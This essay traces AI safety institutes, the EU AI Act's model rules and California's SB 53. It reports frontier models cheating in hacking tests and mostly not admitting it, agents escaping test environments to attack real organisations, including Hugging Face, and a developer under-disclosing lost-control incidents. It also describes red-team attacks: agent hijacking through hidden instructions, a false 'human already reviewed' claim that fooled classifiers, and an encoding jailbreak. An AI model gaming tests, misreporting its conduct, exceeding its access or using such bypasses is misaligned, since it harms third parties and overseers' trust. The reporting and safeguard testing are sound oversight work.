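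The eight-month figure is uncertain. The five fields count equally, so the one hacking benchmark counts as much as all three mathematics benchmarks together, and another equally reasonable weighting would give a different lag. The centre also estimated DeepSeek's hacking score from only some of the tasks. The British institute looked only at hacking and found that DeepSeek V4 Pro and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, performed like closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

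The centre listed among its main results that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. That finding does not favour American companies, which is some evidence against the suspicion that the centre was simply promoting their products.

On 30 October 2026, Japan's institute published a similar test of GLM-5.3, a newer model from the same Chinese company, Z.ai. The model was more than twice as good as its predecessor at writing code for attacks, according to the Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Because these Chinese models are open, even a small institute can test them thoroughly and publish the results without negotiating with the developer.

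### Tests that went wrong

In July 2026 the British institute checked whether models cheated in its hacking tests by getting credit for a task through a route the rules don't allow. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models did, and that most did not admit it when asked. This weakens the one firm inference that tests allow, which is that a model that succeeds at a task is able to do it. Testers now have to read through what the model did as well as check its score. In October the institute released a tool to help with this.

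A more serious failure followed within weeks, when AI agents in a hacking test used their internet access against real people and organisations in a small number of runs. The institute had given them that access because a real attacker would have it. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that models from both Anthropic and OpenAI were involved. The institute disclosed the incident itself and paused its riskiest hacking tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes that let most testing resume around the end of September: tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring, and a review of how it designs the tests.

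The institute had reason to expect trouble, because in April an open-source agent it was running in a closed environment on its own systems had worked out which organisation was running it and who the human operator was. Still, the institute made good use of the August incident. It found out why one Anthropic model, Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker tampers with software that other people rely on. It also built a simulation of the situation to test other models. In that simulation, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made such attacks more often than the company's earlier models.

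### Findings that changed a product

In the clearest case of an institute making a product safer, from July 2025, the American centre found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which can use websites on a person's behalf, including sites where the person is logged in. The flaws at first looked harmless because of other protections. The testers then combined them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using and pose as the user on other sites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

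Over the same summer, the British institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. The two teams met about once a week while OpenAI changed the product, how it enforced its rules and how it trained its misuse detectors. By the end, the testers needed sophisticated methods to beat the full system, and their attempts set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user who did the same.

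At Anthropic, one finding from government testing led to a redesign. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes government tests of Anthropic's classifiers, programs that screen what people ask a model and what it answers. Testers got past an early version by falsely stating that a human had already reviewed the request, and Anthropic fixed that flaw. They also found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that defeats the safeguards. It encoded the exchange and worked across many harmful topics. Anthropic restructured the safeguard in response, because a patch would have stopped only that one attack.

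These cases all come from two posts that the companies published on 12 September 2025. The institutes support them but add little. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* mostly refers readers to the two posts, and so does NIST. According to Transformer, the documents that OpenAI later published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic with its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found, but none from the American centre.

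The documented changes number a few dozen at most, nearly all at two companies that were already more open to outside testing than most. They concern safeguards and security holes. None involved a company cancelling a release, or training a model differently from the start, because an institute had found it too dangerous. Unpublished cases may exist, since companies have little reason to advertise a near miss. Even so, fixing a hole in a product with hundreds of millions of users is valuable, and the institutes cost a tiny fraction of what developers spend.

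### From safety to security

Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, days after the Paris summit. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the change at a security conference in Munich. The government's announcement, carried in ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025), put national security and crime at the centre of the institute's work. Bias and freedom of speech were now outside its remit. Kore and Dhawan cite critics at two British research groups, Demos and the Ada Lovelace Institute, who feared that harms such as discrimination would go unexamined. The institute also removed references to unequal outcomes from its public material.

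People who worry mainly about catastrophe lost much less. The institute's founding document already covered both safety and security, and the institute still studies whether AI systems behave as intended, whether they can escape control and how to supervise them. Its largest grants for that research came a year after the change of name. The new name may have helped, since a security body is easier to defend to ministers tired of the word "safety".

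The American change went further. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US institute CAISI in June 2025 and described it as industry's main point of contact with the government for testing. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the decision as continuing the institute's core mission, which many people had expected the new administration to abolish. Testing did continue, but the centre's present remit, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, limits its risk testing to "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. The centre must also assess foreign models, resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology and secure American dominance of international standards.

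Its latest name follows President Trump's order that federal bodies say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) describes NASA staff hurrying to make the same change.

The centre's main troubles in 2026 were over its leadership and its permission to publish. In April the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned within months. In June the administration told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models, about a week after a presidential order had given the National Security Agency and other bodies a classified testing role. Senator Budd, a Republican, objected. His office's *CAISI Letter* (2026) asks the White House to let the centre keep publishing where possible, partly because it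 had exposed security flaws in DeepSeek's models.

The centre still publishes research, although the Associated Press wrote in November that it had stopped. NIST's publication list includes assessments of GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, all Chinese models released after the reported order or shortly before it. The centre also issued guidance on handling incidents during training and testing. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft opened for comment on 24 November, covers how to measure the extra help a model gives to someone attempting a dangerous task. But the centre no longer publishes assessments of American models. That is a serious loss, because most of the strongest models are American and their weaknesses can't be inferred from those of foreign models.

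Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Critics told the Associated Press that political appointees or the industry might now influence the centre's findings. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring it more money and attention. Both could be right, and outsiders will struggle to judge the centre's independence while its work on American models stays unpublished.

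### The international network

About ten institutes and similar bodies formed an international network after the Seoul summit of May 2024. Its members first met in San Francisco that November, and by July 2025 they had run a joint test of AI agents, covering fraud, cyberattacks and leaks of sensitive information. The network then also dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science by February 2026. It met in Seoul that July to continue work on common testing practices.

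The technical work is useful because results from different countries are comparable only if the testers set up their tests the same way. But two members, Britain and the United States, have run the most substantial joint tests. They agreed in April 2024 to share research and access to models, and later that year they jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, which was worse at hacking than the leading closed American models. Their cooperation has outlasted a change of government in both countries and the American order against publishing.

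### Influence without legal authority

Most criticism of the institutes concerns their dependence on developers' goodwill. The slow start after Bletchley showed the problem, and although access later improved, developers can still decide what to share and how long testers get. *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, from the American advocacy group Center for AI Policy, points out that one early test of an Anthropic model had tight limits on time and resources, and that real users would probably find more ways around the safeguards. Some critics also suspect that governments use the institutes to put off regulation, because a minister with a testing body can claim to be acting on AI without passing a law.

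Defenders answer that goodwill gets testers things that a legal demand might not. A company facing a regulator would probably hand over what the law required, after its lawyers had checked it. OpenAI and Anthropic gave testers unfinished safeguards and talked to them every week, and Anthropic sometimes did so every day. Government testers can also use secret knowledge of weapons and hostile governments, which private auditors can't. These arguments are good for safeguard testing, because the company wants to find the flaws as much as the government does. They are much weaker when a finding would cost the company money, for instance by delaying a model's release for months.

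The American centre's technical skill gave it little influence without authority. Transformer reports that the centre had some of Washington's best AI specialists and seems to have tested Anthropic's Mythos days before the government forced the model offline. The tests appear to have had little effect on that decision, which resulted from a contest between presidential advisers. The British institute has no more legal power, but it is better connected. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and it works closely with the national cyber security agency. A new prime minister could end this influence without changing any law.

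Institutes could still help prepare for regulation, as the British institute's founders intended. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that AISI does not wish to impose requirements on developers but expects its advice to inform formal standards later. In the United States, a House bill called the AI Security and Innovation Act would write the centre's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. A more ambitious draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would authorise $100 million and have the centre license independent auditors of AI models. Developers would have to hire an auditor but could ignore its advice. The EU has gone furthest in linking testing to enforcement, by placing its AI safety unit inside the AI Office, the body that applies the AI Act.

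## The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models

The AI Office has powers that the British and American institutes lack. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers, demand documents from them and require them to open their models for testing. In extreme cases it can order a model off the European market. These powers rest on one chapter of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. The chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and which companies can build into many products.

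The Act as a whole predates the surge of attention. The surge did more to shape the chapter on general-purpose models, although governments had begun drafting rules for such AI before ChatGPT came out.

### How general-purpose models entered the Act

The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 regulated uses of AI. It banned a few, such as social scoring, and set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as sorting job applications. A language model has no fixed use, so it fell outside this scheme until somebody built it into a high-risk product, and then the product's maker had most of the duties.

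The Future of Life Institute, which later organised the pause letter, raised this gap when it commented on the proposal in the summer of 2021. The Council, where national governments negotiate EU laws, at first moved in the opposite direction. That November, Slovenia, which was chairing the talks, drafted a text under which the law would not cover a company just because it offered a general-purpose system. France, the next chair, proposed in May 2022 that some of the high-risk requirements apply to these systems, and the Czech government kept the idea when it took over. Ministers adopted the Council's position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, but the text they approved is dated 25 November. National governments had therefore agreed to regulate general-purpose AI before the surge began. They left most of the details to the Commission to settle later and did not address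 catastrophic risk.

The European Parliament was slower and was still drafting its position when ChatGPT appeared. In April 2023 a dozen members working on the Act, including the lead negotiators Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, answered the pause letter with a letter of their own. They shared some of its concerns, promised rules specifically for foundation models, and called for a world summit on AI. Their letter is the most direct documented link between the public alarm and the Act. That June, Parliament voted 499 to 28 for a position that would require every developer of a foundation model to identify and reduce foreseeable risks and register the model in an EU database.

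### The resistance of France, Germany and Italy

By late October 2023, negotiators for the Council and Parliament had roughly agreed on tiered rules, with stricter duties for the most powerful models. At a meeting on 10 November, France, Germany and Italy opposed any binding rules for foundation models. Parliament's officials walked out two hours early, according to Luca Bertuzzi, who covered the talks for Euractiv. The three governments then circulated a joint paper arguing that the risks lie in how people apply AI and not in the technology itself. They wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish a short description of each model's abilities and limits, and would at first face no penalties for breaking the code.

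France and Germany each had a start-up to protect, Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg. One of Mistral's advisers and early shareholders, Cédric O, had been France's digital minister until 2022. Mistral was only seven months old and had raised its money in the boom that followed ChatGPT. The surge therefore gave Parliament a reason to write strict rules, but it also gave France a national champion that lobbied against them.

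The final talks began on 6 December and ended late on 8 December, and the negotiators settled most of the rules for models during the first night. Every developer of a general-purpose model would have to provide some documentation, but only the developers of the most powerful models would have to assess and reduce severe risks. Open models got a partial exemption, which suited Mistral. The deal kept the codes that the three governments had wanted, but as a way to comply with binding duties. EU ambassadors approved the deal unanimously in February 2024, and the Act appeared in the EU's official journal that July.

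The preamble to the Act offers some evidence of what the surge added to it. It lists risks from the most powerful models, including help with weapons, models that copy themselves, and "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and attributes the list to "international approaches". Negotiators reached their deal five weeks after the Bletchley summit. Without the surge, the EU would probably still have passed an AI Act with some duties for general-purpose AI, but those duties would probably have been modelled on its rules for high-risk products, with no separate tier for catastrophic risks. This is uncertain because Parliament might have gone further than the Council anyway.

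### Which models and which duties

The Act defines a general-purpose model by its generality, which is hard to measure, so the Commission added a rule of thumb in guidelines of July 2025. A model normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video and its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. A company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

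Developers must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of open models are exempt from the first two requirements unless the model poses a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities.

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). A common estimate of training compute is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The factor of six is the number of operations per parameter for each token, roughly two to make a prediction and four to correct the parameters. By this estimate, training Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405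 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens took 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly four times the threshold.

When negotiators chose the compute threshold, GPT-4 and perhaps one or two other models exceeded it. The research group Epoch AI counted more than 30 by the middle of 2025. Compute is only a rough guide to danger. A small model trained on a larger one's answers can be very capable, and a model above the threshold may not pose the systemic risk it is presumed to pose. The Act lets a developer argue that its model poses no such risk, and lets the Commission add models below the threshold to the systemic-risk category or change the threshold.

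A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model has met the threshold or will do so. It must also test the model, including with deliberate attacks; assess and reduce the systemic risks; report serious incidents without undue delay; and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from theft or tampering. These rules do not require developers to get permission before releasing a model. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to bring older models into line.

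### The code of practice

The Act states each duty in a few lines, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, turns these duties into procedures. Thirteen independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting, and about a thousand people and organisations took part. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

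Under the safety chapter, a developer writes a framework much like those that companies promised at Seoul, but must send it to the AI Office. The framework must cover at least four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Before releasing a model, the developer sends the office a report that describes its tests and safeguards and explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. It normally must also use independent outside testers, unless it can show that the model is similar to one already found safe or that it could not find qualified testers. The deadline for first reporting an incident ranges from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for some other serious harms, and is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model.

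Developers still write their own criteria for acceptable risk, as they did after Seoul, but the AI Office can now challenge them.

By early August 2025, 26 companies had signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter and called other parts harmful to innovation. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer had signed.

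Signing the code is voluntary, and companies that refuse have the same legal duties. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply, and the Commission can take their commitments into account when setting a fine. Other companies have to prove compliance in another way and can expect more questions. But signing doesn't give full legal protection, because only formal European standards create a presumption that a developer has met its duties, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains. By October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested any such standards for general-purpose models.

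### The digital omnibus

The Commission proposed amending the Act in November 2025, in a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI. More than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, had asked that summer for a two-year pause on the rules for both high-risk AI and general-purpose models. They got much of what they wanted on high-risk AI, but the duties for models and their dates did not change.

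One reason for the difference was that the high-risk rules depend on detailed technical standards from the European standards bodies, which missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published their first standard in October 2026. National governments were also late. According to the Chinese business outlet Yicai, only eight member states had told the Commission about their contact points for enforcement by March 2026, seven months after the deadline. Developers of general-purpose models already had the code, and they answer to the AI Office in Brussels, so neither reason for delay applied to them.

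Parliament adopted its negotiating position on the amendments by 569 votes to 45, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*, and reached a deal with the Council on 7 May 2026. The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is dated 8 July and took effect later that month, days before the high-risk rules would have begun to apply.

| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date after the omnibus |
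|---|---|---|
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
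| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The omnibus also cut paperwork for smaller companies and moved most requirements for AI in machinery into the separate law on machines (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Industry complained that the wider deregulation drive was too slow, while digital-rights groups said it went too far (Stan, *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, 2026). The legal scholar Raposo, in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), considers the changes mostly cosmetic because the demands on high-risk systems remain excessive and will only take effect later.

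The EU delayed the part of the Act designed in 2021, before the surge, but the chapter most influenced by the surge took effect on time.

### The first use of the enforcement powers

The new powers took effect shortly after incidents of the kind they seemed designed to address. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model broke into three outside organisations. Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face hack from a company blog post, and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

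The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the office asked some developers of the most advanced models how they stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside testers, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The office also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, since many had published little or nothing about their training data. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers, contrasts these requests with the office's very cooperative approach before August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office now expected companies to have their documents ready, and to have either signed the code or found another way to comply.

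In September a Commission spokesman told developers to "get their house in order" and mentioned that the EU could recall models. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, the Commission had never before publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

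More questions followed in November, some from the Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the office. Its chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had worried in 2023 that the warnings about extinction might have come too soon. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* says that the companies had to account for every time a model breached containment, say whether the EU was affected, and explain what they had changed since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) says that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

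By the end of November the Commission had not announced any fines or any orders to change or withdraw a model. If a company fails to answer, the Commission's next step is a further request that carries a fine. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million.

It is disputed whether the Act covers the summer's incidents, and no court has ruled on the question. The Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers think this exemption covers an escape during testing. It would not apply if the escaped model was already on sale in the EU. The answer is less clear for an unreleased model, because the Act also requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that stem from a model's development, and that duty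 would have little effect if the Act applied only after release. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, maintains that the existing rules are adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

### Too strict or too weak

Critics who say the Act holds AI back usually mean the whole Act. Their best examples come from its high-risk rules, under which a small company selling recruitment software might need a quality-management system and extensive records. Those rules mostly don't apply yet, and they are separate from the duties on models. Critics also often cite Meta's 2024 decision to withhold some Llama models from the EU. Meta blamed unpredictable regulation, but its main dispute at the time was over privacy law, and the duties on models did not start until a year later.

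The model rules look affordable for the largest developers. Training a model above the threshold costs tens of millions of dollars or more, and most of the companies that do it had already published safety frameworks and tested for the dangers the code lists. The rules may still delay some releases in Europe, and legal uncertainty is also a burden, especially over copyright, where the duties apply to much smaller companies. But there is little sign that the rules have slowed frontier AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code and have released models faster since.

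That is also the best evidence for the opposite complaint, that the rules are too weak to matter. An open letter to EU leaders from three nonprofits and researchers including Stuart Russell points out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers report about themselves. The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results. The AI Office is far from having that capacity. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, describes an evaluation unit much smaller than the British institute, which has no law to enforce. Recalling a leading American model would also risk a serious dispute with Washington, as both the companies and the Commission know.

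When the July incidents happened, the duties had been in force for almost a year without enforcement, and they did not prevent the escapes. The incidents are a poor test of the enforcement powers that began in August. Those powers have at least made two leading developers answer for incidents they might otherwise have described only in their own words. On the evidence so far, the complaint that the rules are too weak is more convincing than the complaint that they hold developers back. A finding against either company, or a model changed on the Commission's orders, would considerably weaken the first complaint. But if the lawyers are right about the exemption for testing, the EU would have to amend the Act again to cover the kind of incident that alarmed it most.

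## California's SB 53 and the contest over state AI laws

Congress has passed nothing like the EU's AI Act, so the American rules for frontier models come from the states. California matters most because it is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, according to Governor Gavin Newsom's message vetoing SB 1047 (Newsom, 2024). That bill would have required developers to take steps to prevent catastrophes. Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which mostly requires developers to explain how they try to prevent catastrophes.

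### From SB 1047 to SB 53

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. One of its sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the extinction statement, so the bill had an unusually direct link to the warnings of 2023. It applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan before training, keep the ability to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm.

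AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton supported the bill, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. OpenAI, Google, Meta and many investors opposed it, some of them arguing that it would help China. Pho (2026) recalls in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that eight of California's members of Congress also took the unusual step of intervening on a state bill. Wiener made concessions in August, giving up a new state division for frontier models and the penalty for perjury, according to Bustamante in a European legal newsletter. The amended bill passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9.

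Newsom objected mainly that the bill singled out large, expensive models. He argued that smaller ones might prove just as dangerous and that the bill ignored whether anyone was using a model for something risky. The California Chamber of Commerce thanked him for the veto and said the bill would have stifled innovation (CalChamber, 2024). But Newsom also wrote that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he recruited experts to advise on a replacement, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

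These experts published their report in June 2025. In July, Senator Scott Wiener used their recommendations to expand SB 53, according to his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project sponsored the bill (California Legislature analysis, 2025). Anthropic endorsed it that September, while OpenAI lobbied against it. The final Senate vote was 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

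| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train the model | Over 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
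| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 kept the compute threshold that Newsom had criticised in his veto message. It dropped the duties that could have stopped a release or cost a developer a lot of money. For a model that cost $200 million in computing to train, the maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $20 million to $1 million. The bill also sets no safety standard. A California State Assembly committee noted that it only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

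*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators weakened SB 53 further in its last weeks. An earlier draft required outside audits, but the final text only requires large developers to disclose how they use outside assessors. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) adds that late changes narrowed the new whistleblower protections, which cover only employees whose job involves the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who happens to find a problem has to rely on older, more general law.

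### A serious incident under SB 53

Under the text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), later training counts toward the compute threshold for a frontier model. Suppose a developer with revenue of $2 billion last year trains a model with 500 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens. By the estimate C ≈ 6ND, this takes 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³), or 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the threshold. Another 2 × 10²⁵ operations of reinforcement learning bring the total to 1.1 × 10²⁶, which makes it a frontier model and, given the developer's revenue, triggers the full set of duties.

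By the day it releases a new model, the company must have its framework and a report on the model on its website. The framework describes, among other things, how the company sets danger thresholds, uses outside testers, protects unreleased models from theft, and handles the risk that a model used internally gets around the company's supervision. The report summarises the risk assessments and their results. The company also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from its internal use of AI, normally every three months.

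On 1 March the company discovers that an agent running on the model has escaped its control, broken into a hospital's network and disabled equipment, injuring a patient. Loss of control that causes bodily injury is a "critical safety incident", so the company has until 16 March to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. The report must include the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model. If the agent still has access to equipment at other hospitals, the company must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

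The public might never hear about a reported incident, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law and SB 53 doesn't require the company to announce what happened. The state's Office of Emergency Services can pass a report on to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. From 2027 it will also produce a yearly summary with anonymised totals.

If the company hides the incident, only the attorney general can sue, for at most $1 million, or 0.05% of the company's revenue. Breaking a promise in its framework, for instance to keep such agents off the internet, would be a separate violation. A frontier developer with revenue below $500 million would have to report the same incident but would face no civil penalty under the act if it didn't.

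If the agent had stolen the hospital's records without hurting anyone, the company would probably have nothing to report, because financial damage counts only if it exceeds $1 billion. The only other clause that might apply covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, and only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

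### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California passed SB 53. Like SB 1047, it would have banned the release of unreasonably dangerous models, and its penalties went up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amendments removed the ban on release and cut the largest penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and is setting up an office in its financial regulator to oversee developers. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

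Illinois has since enacted a similar law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) says all three laws rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for regulating a technology that changes this fast. SB 53's approach spread quickly, but in New York it replaced a stronger proposal. Developers got the consistent state rules they had asked for, set at the weaker bill's level.

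### What SB 53 has produced

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. By then the largest developers had voluntarily published frameworks. The legislature acknowledged this in the law's preamble, and its only criticism was that some developers' reporting was inconsistent or insufficient. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it said the requirements would formalise what it and other leading companies were already doing.

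Under SB 53, a company can now break the law by violating its own framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of doing so by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards its framework required for a model with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods, and that the framework's wording had been ambiguous. OpenAI had written the framework and could rewrite it. A developer that weakens its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but the state can't object to the change.

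Nobody outside government can yet count the incident reports, because the first official summary is not due until 2027. That summary may omit the best-known incident of the year, OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face in July. State officials said the hack did not meet the reporting threshold, according to Pho. Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have signed the original bill, SB 1047. He has a point, since that bill defined a reportable incident by whether it increased the risk of a catastrophe, and an agent that escapes and attacks another company would have fit that definition much more easily.

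The hack also changed OpenAI's position. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that in August the company asked California to strengthen the law it had lobbied against. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to meet stricter security requirements. One executive told Quiroz-Gutierrez that smaller rivals might struggle to afford this. OpenAI said that its new safeguards had caused great cost and delay. The public interest and OpenAI's commercial interest could both explain the request, but legislators can judge whether monitoring is a good idea without knowing which mattered more.

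California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September without waiting for a stronger law, and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of the month (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). He sued the company on 16 November. *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports a further accusation, that the company stonewalled the state's investigators.

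According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the suit alleges a public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law. Both grounds are much older than SB 53, though the Unfair Competition Law also covers business practices that break other statutes. The penalty is $2,500 per violation for each of two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once, the total would be $400,000, so the court orders Bonta wants and his demand that OpenAI surrender profits matter much more. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesman said the suit singled the company out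 over a problem every major laboratory has found.

So far there is little sign that SB 53 has changed how companies train or test models, though its defenders can fairly say that this was only part of its purpose. *Trust but Verify*, a multi-author Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi, 2026), presents the law as a way to produce evidence for later policy. Under this approach, companies design and disclose their own precautions, and the state checks their claims. By that standard, the reporting threshold is a serious flaw, because it left out the year's most informative example of dangerous AI. The report recommends that California ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents and build the capacity to assess what companies tell it.

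### The attempts at pre-emption

Developers who dislike state laws can ask Congress to override, or pre-empt, them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. In the Senate, Ted Cruz tied the moratorium to federal money for broadband. A five-year compromise failed when Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who had negotiated it, withdrew her support. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

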